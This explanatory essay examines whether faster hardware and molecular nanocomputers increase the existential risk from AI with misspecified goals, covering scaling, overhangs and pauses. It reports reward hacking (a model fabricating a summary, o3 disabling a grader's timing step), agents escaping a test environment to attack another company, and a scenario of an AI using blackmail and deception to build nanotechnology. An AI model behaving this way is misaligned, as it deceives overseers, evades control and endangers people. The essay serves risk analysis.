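# How the hardware and speed of advanced AI affect the existential risk from misspecified goals

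## The question and the terms it uses

An AI system pursues the objective that its training or instructions give it, and that objective rarely matches exactly what its designers want. When the two differ, the system has a *misspecified goal*. Writers on AI safety have argued for more than two decades that a misspecified goal in a capable enough system could lead to an *existential catastrophe*, meaning human extinction or the permanent and drastic loss of humanity's potential. Some add that the danger would be greater if the AI ran on very fast machines or on computers with parts the size of molecules.

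The claim about hardware is comparative. It concerns whether hardware changes the risk from misspecified goals, and how. Someone can think misspecified goals are very dangerous and still doubt that a faster chip changes much, while someone else can find present systems harmless but worry about what happens when they run a thousand times faster. Evidence that AI systems have wrong goals does not settle their disagreement.

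### How an AI comes to pursue a proxy

Nishimura-Gasparian, McCarthy and Lindner (2026), in *Towards Understanding Specification Gaming in Reasoning Models*, gave AI models a clerical job. Each task had its own text file, and the model had to save its answers in a prescribed format. One file, which should have described an article to summarise, was empty. The researchers told the model in the prompt that a program would score the work by loosely checking whether every task had an answer in the right basic format. In one run, Anthropic's model Claude Sonnet 3.7 found the empty file, read the scoring program, and scored well by making up a summary of the missing article.

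The experimenters wanted summaries, but the program measured format, which made format the *proxy*, the measurable stand-in that an AI optimises in place of what its designers want. *Reward hacking* is scoring well on a proxy in a way that defeats its purpose. Nishimura-Gasparian and colleagues call this specification gaming, and they count an action as gaming if it scores highly but developers or users did not intend it. Every frontier model they tested did this at least some of the time in most of their eight settings.

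Checking the format was reasonable, because when people do such work honestly, an answer in the right format nearly always contains a real summary. But once something searches for answers that pass the check, the format is no longer good evidence of a real summary, because an empty answer in the right format also passes. This is an example of Goodhart's law, named after the economist Charles Goodhart, which holds that a measure that becomes a target ceases to be a good measure. *Robust Optimization for Mitigating Reward Hacking with Correlated Proxies* (2026) notes that researchers often explain reward hacking in this way. *Correlated Proxies* (2024) makes the pattern more exact by showing that a proxy may track the true objective well under a system's ordinary behaviour, but optimising the proxy alone can break the correlation and leave the true result worse than at the start. A system's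 *optimisation pressure* is how hard it searches for high-scoring outcomes, and much of the worry about hardware is that cheap computation allows more of it.

A more capable AI may understand what its designers meant and still not do it. METR's *Recent Frontier Models Are Reward Hacking* (2025) gives an example. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, asked OpenAI's model o3 for a fast piece of code for a graphics chip. The code o3 wrote found the answer the grader had already computed and returned that, and it disabled the step that let the grader measure the running time. The testers then asked o3 ten times whether the plan kept to the user's intention, and it answered no every time. Ignorance therefore does not explain its behaviour, though it could explain that of an older AI that exploited the scoring of a boat-racing game with no idea what people intended the game to be about.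 Turner's doctoral thesis, *On Avoiding Power-Seeking by Artificial Intelligence* (2022), makes the same point about hypothetical systems, which may know perfectly well what people wanted and still search for whatever scores best.

### From a wrong score to a catastrophe

Inventing a summary is far less serious than causing human extinction, and METR describes the cheating it observed as relatively benign, since the resulting programs usually fail in ways that anyone can notice. The formal definitions do not establish a link to catastrophe either. Skalse, Howe and colleagues (2022), in *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*, define an unhackable proxy as one where raising the expected proxy score can never lower the expected true score. A proxy is therefore hackable if there are two policies (rules for choosing actions) that the proxy ranks one way and the true objective ranks the other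 way. But *A Definition of Catastrophic Performance* (2026) points out that hackability in this sense does not determine whether the policy an agent ends up with does good or harm, let alone catastrophic harm. The two policies might differ only slightly, or training might never reach the bad one.

The usual explanation of how small errors lead to large ones is *instrumental convergence*. A system can achieve most goals better with more resources, and is likely to fail if someone switches it off, so systems with very different goals would tend to gather resources and avoid shutdown. Turner retells a thought experiment by the AI pioneer Marvin Minsky, in which a machine whose task is to prove the Riemann hypothesis turns the whole Earth into computers to improve its chances. People proved the hypothesis with the help of AI in November 2026, and nothing of the sort happened. The argument concerns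 a system that maximises its probability of success without limit and has the means to act on the result. The 2026 proof therefore does not refute it, but does show how much it depends on those two conditions.

The computer scientist Yann LeCun objects that machines will have no desire to preserve themselves unless someone programs it in. The convergence argument does not depend on such a desire. It requires a search over plans, some of which score badly because the machine is switched off before completing them. During OpenAI evaluations in 2026, hundreds of AI agents whose tasks had no legitimate solution broke out of their test environment and attacked the systems of another company, Hugging Face. Ajeya Cotra, who co-wrote an investigation of the incident, said that the agents sought better internet access partly because it might be useful in general, and not only because it would help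 them cheat. The incident shows that resource-gathering can appear in systems with modest assignments, although a single case cannot show how common such behaviour is.

### Goals badly stated and goals wrongly learned

Misspecification is one part of the *alignment problem*, which is how to design capable AI systems whose behaviour serves human purposes. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) names three conditions for losing control of an AI: it has the capabilities to undermine control, it has a propensity to use them that way, and people deploy it where it has the access and opportunity to do so. A misspecified goal can give an AI this propensity, but so can a person who deliberately directs it to escape control, and stating goals carefully would not help with that. Hardware mainly affects the capabilities.

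An AI can end up with a wrong goal in two ways. Designers may state the goal badly, as with the format check. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* cites an experiment in which human feedback made AI systems better at convincing evaluators that their answers were correct, but no better at producing correct answers. Or designers may state the goal well and the system may learn a different one. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025) recounts a well-known case in which researchers rewarded an agent in a video game only for collecting a coin, which was always at the end of the level. When they moved the coin, the agent ignored it and still ran to the end of the level. Technical papers often call the first problem "goal misspecification" and the second "goal misgeneralisation". Both are misspecified goals in the broad sense of a trained or given objective that differs from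 what the designers want. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* holds that either is enough on its own to produce a dangerous agent.

*Goal Misgeneralization* (Shah, Varma and colleagues, 2022) describes a small simulated world that shows how growing skill can make a wrongly learned goal harmful. An agent earned reward by chopping trees. Trees grew back faster when more of them were standing, so the best policy was to chop sparingly when few remained. The agent learned continuously, without resets. While it was clumsy, getting better at chopping always increased its reward, and nothing in its experience distinguished "chop sustainably" from "chop as fast as possible". Once it became good at chopping, it cut down every tree in most copies of the world, then went a long time with almost no reward before it learned to chop sparingly. In other runs, the experimenters set the minimum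 regrowth rate to zero, and the trees died out permanently.

The reward stayed correct while the agent's skill changed. Shah and colleagues also found that a competent agent can do worse than an incompetent one. In another experiment, an agent had learned to follow an expert around a course. When they replaced the expert with a guide that always took the wrong route, the agent followed it and collected large penalties. An agent that acted at random or stood still would usually have scored zero or one. *The Alignment Problem from a Deep Learning Perspective* (2022) explains why the usual remedies may not help. A system might plan using a model of how the world responds and a separate model of what counts as good. If the second model is biased, improving the first makes the system better at bringing about the wrong outcomes.

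The arguments about growing capability, resources and shutdown, and the time left for correction apply both to goals that designers state badly and to goals that a system learns wrongly. Formal results on proxies and experiments on reward hacking apply more directly to badly stated goals, since they compare a proxy score with a true one. Applying them to a wrongly learned goal requires the extra assumption, often a reasonable one, that the learned goal serves as the proxy.

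### Thinking faster, thinking better and running many copies

The phrase "more capable" is too vague for a question about hardware. In *Superintelligence* (2014), the philosopher Nick Bostrom distinguishes three forms that a greater-than-human intellect might take. A speed superintelligence "can do all that a human intellect can do, but much faster", as quoted in *Building Safer AGI by introducing Artificial Stupidity* (2018). A collective superintelligence consists of many smaller intellects that together far outperform any existing group. A quality superintelligence is at least as fast as a human mind and vastly smarter, in roughly the way that people are smarter than other animals.

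An AI's speed and its number of copies are easy to confuse because increasing either gets more thinking done per day. *Superintelligence 5*, a reading-group guide to Bostrom's chapter, gives the example of searching for a fact on the internet. A person who runs at ten times normal speed will find it ten times sooner, while ten people searching side by side will find it only a little sooner than one. Adding copies helps when a task splits into parts, but it also adds communication overhead. A chain of dependent steps finishes sooner when *serial speed* increases, meaning the number of such steps that one copy completes per second.

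Hardware affects each form differently. Faster components raise serial speed, while cheaper or more plentiful ones allow more copies. Genewein, Franklin and colleagues (2026), in *From AGI to ASI*, a study largely by Google DeepMind researchers, make the same distinction between deepening a sequential computation and widening a parallel one. Quality is less simply related to hardware. Better hardware can help to improve it by allowing larger models and longer training, but the same program on a faster chip makes the same mistakes sooner. *Building Safer AGI by introducing Artificial Stupidity* observes that an AI held to human speed could still think qualitatively better than people do. Hutter (2012), in *Can Intelligence Explode?*, also distinguishes an explosion in speed from an explosion in intelligence.

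Bostrom expects the forms to lead to one another eventually, since a fast mind could spend its extra time designing a better one. *Superintelligence 5* reports this as a difference between "direct reach", where the three forms are good at different tasks, and "indirect reach", where they are equal. An argument about speed that moves from direct to indirect reach needs evidence for that step.

### The four links

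For hardware to raise the existential risk from misspecified goals in the way its proponents describe, four things have to hold:

1. Better hardware makes AI faster or cheaper to run.
2. The extra speed or cheapness adds capability, or reduces the understanding that people need in order to build a capable AI.
3. A more capable system pushes a misspecified goal to worse outcomes.
4. People have less time to notice the error and correct it.

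Versions of the argument differ in which links matter most. An AI that gained only serial speed would choose no better or worse than before, but its overseers would have less time. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* emphasizes capability instead, arguing that more computation makes losing control more likely because escaping control takes skill. It also argues that more computation makes losing control more severe, because skills such as designing bioweapons increase the damage a system can do.

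Evidence on whether hardware makes AI faster or cheaper comes from physics, engineering and price records. Genewein and colleagues estimate that computation per dollar has grown by a factor of about 1.5 a year over six decades. They estimate that spending on hardware grows by a factor of 2.5 a year and the efficiency of algorithms by a factor of 3. Over ten years at these rates, computation per dollar would grow by a factor of about 58 and algorithmic efficiency by a factor of about 59,000. On past trends, better chips contribute the least of the three. Hardware alone would have a dramatic effect only if it broke from its trend, for example through the nanocomputers that some engineers have proposed.

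Studies of how performance grows with computation provide evidence on whether more hardware makes AI more capable. Genewein and colleagues report that such scaling laws have predicted improvement well over limited ranges, but that simple versions sometimes fail. The claim that abundant hardware lets people build systems they do not understand rests mostly on argument. So does the idea of a *hardware overhang*, a stock of computing power large enough to run many powerful AIs as soon as the software exists.

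Theorems and experiments both address whether capability makes a wrong goal worse. A theorem shows what follows from its assumptions, but not whether real systems satisfy them. Experiments test real systems, though only at stakes low enough for a laboratory. In *Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI*, Uuk, Koivula and colleagues (2026) graded 19 empirical studies on how well they measured what they set out to measure and how far their findings carry over to real use. They rated the evidence for reward hacking and the evidence for wrongly learned goals each as "weakly plausible", which is a grade of the evidence and not a probability. No study scored high on carrying over to real use, and the systems studied date from mid-2025 or earlier. Uuk and colleagues add that a realistic test for the most dangerous properties may be one that no responsible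 researcher would run.

Turner describes goal-setting as a game played in rounds. Designers supply an objective, the agent optimises it, and the designers see what went wrong and revise it. The game fails if the agent does something irreversible in one round, as when a factory robot breaks expensive equipment before anyone can amend its instructions. Faster hardware leaves less time to correct a mistake because it shortens the agent's part of each round, while much of the human part takes as long as before. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* gives the example of an engineered virus. Even with help from friendly AIs, people might need months or years to get a vaccine into use, because clinical trials and manufacturing take time no matter how quickly someone designs it.

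Overseers can buy fast computers too and use them to monitor the AI. Genewein and colleagues expect better machines to help people, but to benefit AI systems disproportionately. Scenarios can illustrate how such an imbalance might develop, but not how likely it is. Researchers use growth models to estimate how long a *takeoff*, the transition from roughly human-level AI to AI far beyond that level, would last. The closest thing to direct observation comes from automated systems that have already acted too fast for their human supervisors to keep up, though with much less at stake.

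## Would powerful molecular computers lead to AI that nobody understands?

Molecular nanotechnology is a proposed technology for building products with atomic precision, including copies of its own machinery. Nobody has built it. Its advocates expect it to make *nanocomputers* possible. These would have molecule-sized parts and be far denser than today's chips. Eliezer Yudkowsky, one of the earliest writers on the danger of AI with wrong goals, thought a desktop nanocomputer could probably have more processing power than all living human brains combined. An AI would run very fast on it. Yudkowsky also feared that people could use such a machine to build an AI they did not understand, a worry that would remain even if the AI thought no faster than a person.

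### Which technology should come first

Yudkowsky set out the argument in a chapter of Bostrom and Cirkovic's *Global Catastrophic Risks* (2008). It starts from the premise that people have little control over technology. One well-funded group can speed up a technology, but slowing one down takes the cooperation of a majority, and stopping one tends to require everybody. Yudkowsky therefore suggests asking in what order people would prefer technologies to arrive, given their limited ability to speed them up or delay them.

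Yudkowsky argued that, all else being equal, AI with sound goals, which he calls Friendly AI, should come before nanotechnology. Friendly AI should help people considerably in handling nanotechnology. The usual plan for nanotechnology was to develop defensive shields before offensive weapons, but Yudkowsky doubted that people could manage this alone, because attack usually takes less sophistication than defence. Guns, for example, came centuries before bulletproof vests. He could see no way for nanotechnology to make Friendly AI easier, so people who survived nanotechnology would still have to deal with AI. Huge nanocomputers might, however, make AI in general easier to build, which would widen the gap between people's ability to build an AI and their ability to choose its goals.

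The same reasoning applies to any improvement in computers. More computing power lets people develop AI with less theoretical understanding but, in Yudkowsky's view, doesn't help them give it the right goals, so he considers it a net harm. He half-jokingly proposed a version of Moore's law in which the IQ needed to destroy the world falls by one point every eighteen months.

In an online essay from the same year, Yudkowsky imagined a future in which nanotechnology arrives gradually and emulated human researchers race to upgrade themselves, but then rejected this scenario and predicted that someone would "brute-force an unFriendly AI" on a nanocomputer and that the world would end soon afterwards. One reader doubted that any realistic amount of computing power would be enough and asked for an argument that it would. Another argued that the obstacle was software, because IBM's Roadrunner supercomputer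 already matched average estimates of the brain's computing power.

The essay did not explain what brute force would involve, but Yudkowsky's chapter discusses two methods that fit. One is evolutionary programming, in which a computer generates many variants of a program, keeps those that do best on a test, and repeats. This takes a lot of computation and little theory. According to Yudkowsky, it produces code that usually does what people ask under the conditions they tested, but that may also do something else. The procedure selects programs only by their test scores, which are a proxy for what people want. The other method is the neural network, a program that learns by adjusting a large set of numbers. Yudkowsky called neural networks opaque because a user has no idea how they reach their decisions. In the chapter's nightmare scenario, researchers end up with mature, powerful and public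 techniques that can produce AI, but that nobody can use to produce Friendly AI without redoing three decades of work.

The argument works only if computing power can substitute for understanding when people build an AI, but not when they set its goals. The first part is fairly safe to assume. *Superintelligence 27*, a later guide from the reading group on Nick Bostrom's book, illustrates it with a set of curves, each joining the combinations of hardware and software that play the board game Go equally well. A worse algorithm can match a better one if it has enough hardware.

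The second half is more doubtful, because safety researchers also use computing power to run experiments on misbehaving models, train one system to monitor another, or analyse the inside of a network. Yudkowsky answered in the 2008 discussion that the theory needed to hack together an unfriendly AI is largely distinct from the theory needed to build a Friendly one. That follows if, as Yudkowsky believed, a Friendly AI has to keep a precisely stable goal while repeatedly rewriting itself, because a faster computer does little to supply the missing mathematics. If sound goals come instead from trial and error on real systems, better hardware helps with goals as well, and it is a net harm only if it helps the people building more capable AI more.

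A badly understood AI would also have to be able to do irreparable damage before anyone built a better one. Yudkowsky thought this likely because of a *first-mover effect*, in which the outcome depends mainly on the character of whichever AI first passes some threshold, such as the ability to improve itself rapidly. If that AI has bad goals, later ones with good goals come too late to affect the outcome. *Book review* (2008), an early response to the collection, called some of the chapter's claims about the speed of an AI takeover implausible, but noted that the argument requires only an important first-mover advantage, which depends weakly on speed. That reading is fair, but without such an advantage, people and better-behaved AIs could contain the danger from one opaque AI among many comparable ones.

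### Bostrom's list of what better hardware does

In chapter 14 of *Superintelligence*, Bostrom discusses the broader question of whether people should welcome hardware progress. *Superintelligence 27* summarises the chapter and adds replies from Kenzi Amodei, who agrees that people probably should not celebrate faster chips but disputes two of Bostrom's reasons.

The first effect on Bostrom's list is that machine intelligence arrives sooner, which he thinks is probably bad. Humanity runs some risk each year in its present condition, from war or pandemics for example, and it will run a separate one-off risk when it makes the transition to advanced AI. Delay is worthwhile if a year of preparation reduces the transition risk by more than the risk of waiting another year. Bostrom believes it does, because he judges the yearly risk to be comparatively low.

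Amodei replies with an argument from astronomy. People can detect about 10²² stars and have seen no sign of a civilisation spreading among them, so at least one step between a star's formation and a visible spacefaring civilisation must be extremely hard to pass. This step, known as the Great Filter, may lie in the past, if life hardly ever begins, but one way of reasoning about humanity's position suggests that it more probably lies ahead. AI of the kind Bostrom fears is unlikely to be the filter, because an AI that took over its planet and then colonised space would be as visible as the civilisation it replaced. Amodei therefore argues that people should worry more about disasters that come before AI, including ones they have not thought of, and that waiting is more dangerous than Bostrom supposes.

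Readers in the discussion raised two objections. The first was that an AI could destroy its makers without colonising anything, so astronomers would see nothing. The second was that the known risks before AI, even added together, do not look deadly enough to stop nearly every civilisation, which is some evidence that the filter is behind us. Both weaken Amodei's reply, and the second would restore Bostrom's view that waiting is fairly safe.

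Bostrom's next effect, the one that worried Yudkowsky, is that having more hardware at a given time lets people build machine intelligence with less understanding and makes them more likely to use brute-force techniques. This probably makes the result more dangerous.

Third, more hardware probably means a larger hardware overhang and therefore a faster takeoff. Bostrom sees one advantage in a fast takeoff, which is that it makes a *singleton* (a single decision-making body with no serious rival) more likely, and a singleton would avoid the dangers of competition between several powers. But people would have less opportunity to respond during the transition and less ability to limit how much hardware an AI could access. Small projects would also have a better chance of winning, and Bostrom thinks they are less likely to be careful.

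The point about small projects has not held up well so far. Cheaper computation lets a small group repeat what the leaders did a few years earlier, but the leaders have stayed ahead by spending more. Spending on hardware grows much faster than computation per dollar, according to the estimates from Genewein and colleagues given earlier. A sudden supply of cheap nanocomputers could still change this, because small groups could then afford computation that only the best-funded projects can afford now.

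Hardware also has indirect benefits. It made the internet possible, and the internet helped people who worry about AI find one another and develop their ideas. Bostrom replies that existing hardware is good enough for most such purposes. Amodei finds this plausible but notes that people could have made the same mistake at almost any time. People in the nineteenth century probably thought they had enough machines, and people in the 1960s probably thought they had plenty of computation.

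Bostrom concludes that more hardware is bad on balance from the impersonal perspective, which counts everyone who might ever live. Speed looks better from a perspective that counts only people alive now, because most of them will die within a century unless advanced technology saves them. *Superintelligence 27* adds that once society has even a modest chance of greatly extending life by other means, people who take the second view have much more to lose from a catastrophe and should become more cautious.

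The guide also warns about brittle arguments, and that warning applies to this list. Bostrom gives the direction of each item's effect but not its size, so a reader who thinks one item is ten times as important as he does can reach the opposite conclusion. The items about understanding and overhang are the most useful for a question about misspecified goals, because researchers can test them using history and arithmetic.

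### How nanotechnology as a whole affects the risk

In *Evaluating Future Nanotechnology*, Umbrello and Baum (2018) ask whether society should pay for research into *atomically precise manufacturing*, a form of molecular nanotechnology. They consider its effects on material wealth, the environment, military affairs, surveillance, AI and space travel. Their framework adds up the value of these effects, plus a remainder for any they have missed. They judge only whether each effect is likely to be good or bad, and roughly how large, without assigning numbers.

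Umbrello and Baum find that atomically precise manufacturing would probably increase the risk from AI. It could speed up computers, and faster computers could shorten takeoff. People can train an AI to behave well while it is still improving, so a shorter takeoff leaves less time for training and makes bad behaviour more likely. Yudkowsky's argument is instead about how little people need to know before they can build the AI.

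The AI researcher Ben Goertzel considers a very fast takeoff very unlikely but thinks it becomes more likely as the technologies around AI advance. He wants people to develop advanced AI as early as possible relative to nanotechnology and 3D printing. Yudkowsky also wanted AI before nanotechnology, but only Friendly AI, and hurrying AI whose goals nobody knew how to set would not have served that aim. The two recommendations agree only if early AI is likely to have sound goals, or if an early AI with bad goals would be weak enough for people to correct.

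AI might also make nanotechnology safer. Umbrello and Baum report Bostrom's argument that AI should come first because it could reduce the risks of atomically precise manufacturing, and they connect this with the hope that a well-trained AI would coordinate people and manage the technology ethically. They object that the argument assumes nanotechnology without AI would do net harm, whereas they tentatively estimate a net benefit, mainly because cheap solar panels and machines that remove carbon dioxide from the air might solve climate change. This objection is weaker than it looks, because an AI that managed nanotechnology well would still be valuable if nanotechnology were beneficial on average but carried a small risk of disaster.

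Nanotechnology might make AI safer. Small, cheap sensors could help governments find groups that are building AI and check that they take precautions. Umbrello and Baum treat this as a possible benefit with serious downsides for privacy and international relations. It is the clearest reply to Yudkowsky, who saw no way for nanotechnology to help with Friendly AI. Surveillance could stop people from building an AI before they knew how to set its goals, though it would not make those goals more accurate. But atomically precise manufacturing would also make powerful computers easier to produce and perhaps easier to hide, so governments would have more of them to find.

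Umbrello and Baum think that nanotechnology would, on balance, make AI risk worse. They think the effect could be large if AI catastrophe is a large risk and takeoff speed matters, but that nanotechnology has relatively little influence on takeoff, which depends heavily on software. If the risk from AI takeoff is large compared with the risk from climate change, their overall judgment of nanotechnology could become negative.

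All of this assumes that the technology arrives mature and more or less complete. *A Comprehensive Analysis of the Future of Atomically Precise Manufacturing* (2024) criticises the literature, including Umbrello and Baum, for considering only the most futuristic form. A partial version might improve chips a little each year, as ordinary manufacturing does. In 2008, Yudkowsky was willing to believe in gradual progress of this kind, because complicated products would still be hard to design and debug even after machines could make anything. A factory can also make half or nine-tenths of its own parts before it can make them all. Gradual progress would spread the extra computing power over years and give people time to see how each step affected AI.

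The technology may also be far off. *Risks from atomically precise manufacturing*, a survey of the problem, reports a guess by Ben Snodin of the research group Rethink Priorities that advanced nanotechnology has a 4–5% chance of arriving by 2040. Snodin calls the guess unstable, and the survey notes that automated research could bring the date much closer. If automated research does lead to nanotechnology, capable AI will have come first, because the automation depends on it.

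### Deep learning as a test of the brute-force claim

Since 2008, developers have built capable AI by a method that looks much like brute force. In *deep learning*, they choose the general design of a large neural network and a procedure for training it. A computer then adjusts billions of numbers until the network does well on enormous amounts of data. Nobody writes down the rules that the finished system follows. Researchers can identify some of what happens inside it, but they cannot read its goals off the numbers, and they learn how it behaves mostly by testing it. For example, METR discovered that OpenAI's o3 was cheating on programming tasks, as described earlier, by observing what the model did, and had no advance warning from its design.

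Yudkowsky's chapter was right on an important point. Researchers ended up with powerful, public techniques that can build an AI but give no assurance about its goals. The main one is neural networks, which the chapter had called opaque. Computing power was a large part of why they succeeded. Neural networks were decades old, and they overtook rival methods once researchers could train large ones on a lot of data.

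But the computers were ordinary. In 2012 Alex Krizhevsky, Ilya Sutskever and Geoffrey Hinton trained an image-recognition network on two graphics cards made for video games, and it beat its competitors by a wide margin. Later systems used many thousands of specialised chips, all made by newer versions of the same manufacturing methods. None of them needed a nanocomputer. The reader who doubted that raw computing power would be enough was also partly right, because algorithms improved greatly over the same period. At the rates given by Genewein and colleagues, algorithms improve far more over ten years than computation per dollar does.

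The algorithmic gains came from human ingenuity, so they show that hardware was not enough, and one could take them as evidence against the brute-force claim. However, most of them were more efficient ways to train networks and revealed little about what a trained network had learned. Someone can understand why one training method needs a third of the computation of another without knowing what goal the resulting system pursues. Yudkowsky's phrase "theoretical sophistication" covers both kinds of knowledge, but in deep learning, knowledge of how to train networks grew quickly while knowledge of what they had learned lagged behind.

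The neural networks that Yudkowsky called opaque in 2007 were tiny by present standards, so limited computing power had not kept them transparent. Cheap computation made this already opaque method the most successful one, which gave researchers less reason to pursue methods that were easier to inspect. If chips had stopped improving in 2008, developers might have put more effort into those methods, or they might have reached the same opaque systems more slowly, and no experiment can show which.

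People already build AI that they do not understand, so the worst of what Yudkowsky predicted from nanocomputers has partly happened without them. A nanocomputer would let people build larger AI, and might make even cruder methods practical, such as evolving programs from scratch, which would leave people with even less idea of what they were getting. It could also help researchers study networks, which takes a great deal of computation. Both effects are smaller than the change from AI that developers understood to AI that they did not, which happened on ordinary chips. A more distinctive danger is that nanocomputers could provide a great deal of computing power all at once.

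### Counting the copies in an overhang

AI Impacts, a research group that studies the future of AI, counts hardware towards an overhang if people can divert it to running powerful AI, even if it is now doing other work. Training a modern AI takes far more computation than running it, so a developer who has just trained one already owns enough machines to run a great many copies.

The number of copies is the computing power used for training divided by the computing power needed to run one copy. Suppose a developer trains a language model with 100 billion parameters (adjustable numbers) on 20 trillion tokens (words or pieces of words). A common rule of thumb is that training takes about six arithmetic operations per parameter per token, which comes to 1.2 × 10²⁵ operations. If training lasts ten million seconds, or nearly four months, the machines must perform 1.2 × 10¹⁸ operations a second.

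Running the finished model takes about two operations per parameter per token, so a copy that produces 50 tokens a second needs 10¹³ operations a second. Dividing the training machines' total operations per second by this figure shows that they could run 120,000 copies at once.

If a model with N parameters is trained on D tokens in T seconds, and each copy runs at r tokens a second, the number of copies is (6ND ÷ T) ÷ (2Nr), which simplifies to 3D ÷ (Tr). The size of the model cancels out because training and running both take computation in proportion to it. In practice the number is often lower, since chips running a model spend much of their time waiting for data, and long documents require extra computing resources. If running were only a tenth as efficient as training, the developer could still run 12,000 copies.

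If nanocomputers then made computation a thousand times cheaper, the same money would run a thousand times as many copies, each with the same goals and any errors in them. The overhang would let a badly specified AI do more work in its first weeks, and it would remove the period when there are few enough copies for people to watch closely.

Yudkowsky's chapter mentions another way for an AI to gain hardware suddenly. Once it is competent enough, it might take over a huge number of machines that its developer does not own, which Yudkowsky describes as eating the internet. A commenter in the discussion of *Superintelligence 6*, the reading group's guide to Bostrom's chapter on the speed of takeoff, found the general case for such a jump weak. The commenter argued that if an AI can suddenly use resources that it could not use the day before, something other than the resources must explain the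 change. An AI might earn or steal money for more machines, but the commenter thought this would matter mainly to a handful of people working in a basement, since a project with a government's budget would already have the machines.

That is a good objection to the idea of a jump in intelligence, but a weaker one to the idea of a jump in the number of copies. The developer could choose to run 120,000 copies the day after training ends, without any sudden change in ability. How much they could achieve is less clear, because many tasks cannot be divided into 120,000 parts and the machines usually have other work, such as serving customers.

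Yudkowsky also described a case in which the overhang disappears. If people first emulate human brains when computers are so slow that the emulations run at a hundredth of human speed, the first emulations bring no special advantage. An overhang forms when hardware runs ahead of software, so it stays small if the software is ready before fast hardware is. *Superintelligence 27* reports that Bostrom similarly suggests emulations might produce a slower takeoff because they would use hardware less efficiently, although according to the guide there is also an unusual reason to expect abrupt progress with them.

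### Whether a pause would make things worse

Some people use this to argue against pausing AI development. Suppose governments stop companies from developing more capable AI for five years but let chips improve. When the pause ends, developers could immediately train a much larger system, and capabilities would jump. Overseers would then have less time to notice that a goal was wrong than if progress had been steady. On this view, the pause could increase the danger.

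The growth rates given earlier allow a rough estimate of the jump. Each year, computation per dollar grows by a factor of 1.5, spending by 2.5 and the efficiency of algorithms by 3. Together, they increase the computing power that goes into the largest systems, adjusted for better algorithms, by a factor of about 11 a year. The table compares five years of this growth with two kinds of pause. The last column shows how long the same growth would take at the normal pace.

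| Over five years | Growth in adjusted computing power | Equivalent at the normal pace |
|---|---|---|
| No pause | about 180,000-fold | 5 years |
| Algorithms stand still, budgets stay level, chips improve | about 7.6-fold | about 10 months |
| Algorithms stand still, budgets and chips keep growing | about 740-fold | about 2 years 9 months |

If budgets stay level, a five-year pause stores up about ten months of progress. Developers could make that progress in one step when the pause ended, which is a real danger, but they would still be more than four years behind where they would otherwise have been. The jump would be much larger if companies kept buying chips at an increasing rate throughout the pause. They would have less reason to, since demand for chips comes largely from the prospect of training and running better models, although they might stockpile chips if they knew when the pause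 would end. Secret work on algorithms would also enlarge the jump.

Nanocomputers would greatly change the estimate, because a millionfold gain in computing power equals nearly six years of progress at the normal pace. If that gain arrived during a pause, developers could end the pause ahead of where the old trend would have put them. The overhang argument is therefore much stronger against a pause that lets a radically new kind of computer appear than against one with only ordinary progress in chips.

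In *Are There Examples of Overhang for Other Technologies?* (2023), Jeffrey Heninger of AI Impacts looked for past technologies that stopped progressing for a while as the things they depended on kept improving, then leapt back to their old trend when work resumed. He did not find a clear case. This should make people only slightly less confident that a leap would follow a pause in AI, because few technologies have depended on an input that improves as fast as computer chips do, and fewer still have stopped while that input went on improving.

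Chess provides evidence about how far software can lag behind hardware. In *Measuring hardware overhang* (2020), Michael Hippke estimated how well the modern chess program Stockfish would play on old machines. He found that on an ordinary personal computer from 1994, it would be about as strong as Deep Blue, the IBM supercomputer that beat world champion Garry Kasparov in 1997. In that sense, chess had a hardware overhang for more than two decades, because personal computers were powerful enough to play at a champion's level but people did not know how to program them to do it.

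But the overhang did not lead to a sudden leap. Chess programs improved gradually through many small changes, and developers tested many of these by playing huge numbers of games on modern computers. With only machines from 1994, they would probably have taken far longer to write Stockfish. Developers thus needed new hardware to write software that used old hardware well, which makes it less likely that someone will stumble on a vastly better algorithm for chips that are already available. Hippke also found that chess programs based on neural networks lose more strength on slow machines than traditional ones do. Today's AI consists of neural networks, so the Stockfish result may overstate how well future AI would run on old chips.

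In *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025), Yudkowsky and Nate Soares argue for an international halt that would keep chips from accumulating freely. They want an international authority to monitor any large collection of advanced chips, with a threshold as low as eight of the best chips of 2024, and they want to outlaw publishing research on more efficient AI techniques. Such a halt would address both the hardware and the algorithmic progress that create an overhang. It is also much harder to achieve than a ban on large training runs, and by Yudkowsky's 2008 reasoning it is a strategy that needs almost everyone to cooperate. The overhang objection is strongest against a ban on training runs alone, which governments are more likely to agree on.

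Any pause would start with the existing stock of chips. Most of these are in use, so a developer who wanted them for a new AI would have to take them from paying users. But the stock would be larger if the pause started a year later, so people who fear an overhang have a reason to prefer an early pause and to want it to cover chip production.

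## Scenarios in which a fast AI acts before anyone can correct it

People can correct an AI's misspecified goal only if they notice the error while they can still stop the AI. A very fast AI might not leave them enough time. Yudkowsky described two ways this could happen in 2008, one in the chapter that also argued for building Friendly AI before nanotechnology and the other in an online essay. Both include enough figures for readers to check the calculations and repeat them for a slower AI.

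### A week that lasts 19,000 years

Yudkowsky (2008) supposes that an AI thinks a million times faster than a person, completing a year of thought in about 32 seconds. It has an internet connection but no laboratory or robots, so it has to wait for people to carry out any physical task. It therefore looks for what Yudkowsky calls *rapid infrastructure*, a means of changing the world on a large scale at closer to its own speed. His example is molecular nanotechnology.

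The AI begins with proteins, chains of small molecules that fold into shapes that largely determine what they do. It designs DNA sequences for proteins that will fold into the parts of a simple machine. It emails the sequences to laboratories that make DNA and proteins to order, some of which advertised a turnaround of 72 hours. Then it uses payment, blackmail or deception to get someone to receive the vials and mix them. The proteins join into a crude machine that works in liquid and follows instructions to build things, much as ribosomes build proteins in living cells. The AI uses this machine to make better ones until it has molecular nanotechnology.

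Yudkowsky guesses that all this could take about a week from the moment the AI can solve the folding problem. He equates that week with 19,500 years of the AI's own time, although a million weeks is closer to 19,200 years. From then on, events happen at the AI's pace. It doesn't need to hate people to harm them, because it rearranges matter to suit its goal and they are made of matter it can use. Yudkowsky writes that it is already too late by the time someone has thought the words "I should do something".

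The laboratory's 72-hour turnaround takes up three of the seven days, and the other four have to cover delivery, mixing and several generations of machines. The timeline therefore depends mostly on couriers and chemistry, and a slower AI would wait just as long for deliveries. A faster AI can do more thinking while it waits, and can more quickly finish any design work that has to come first.

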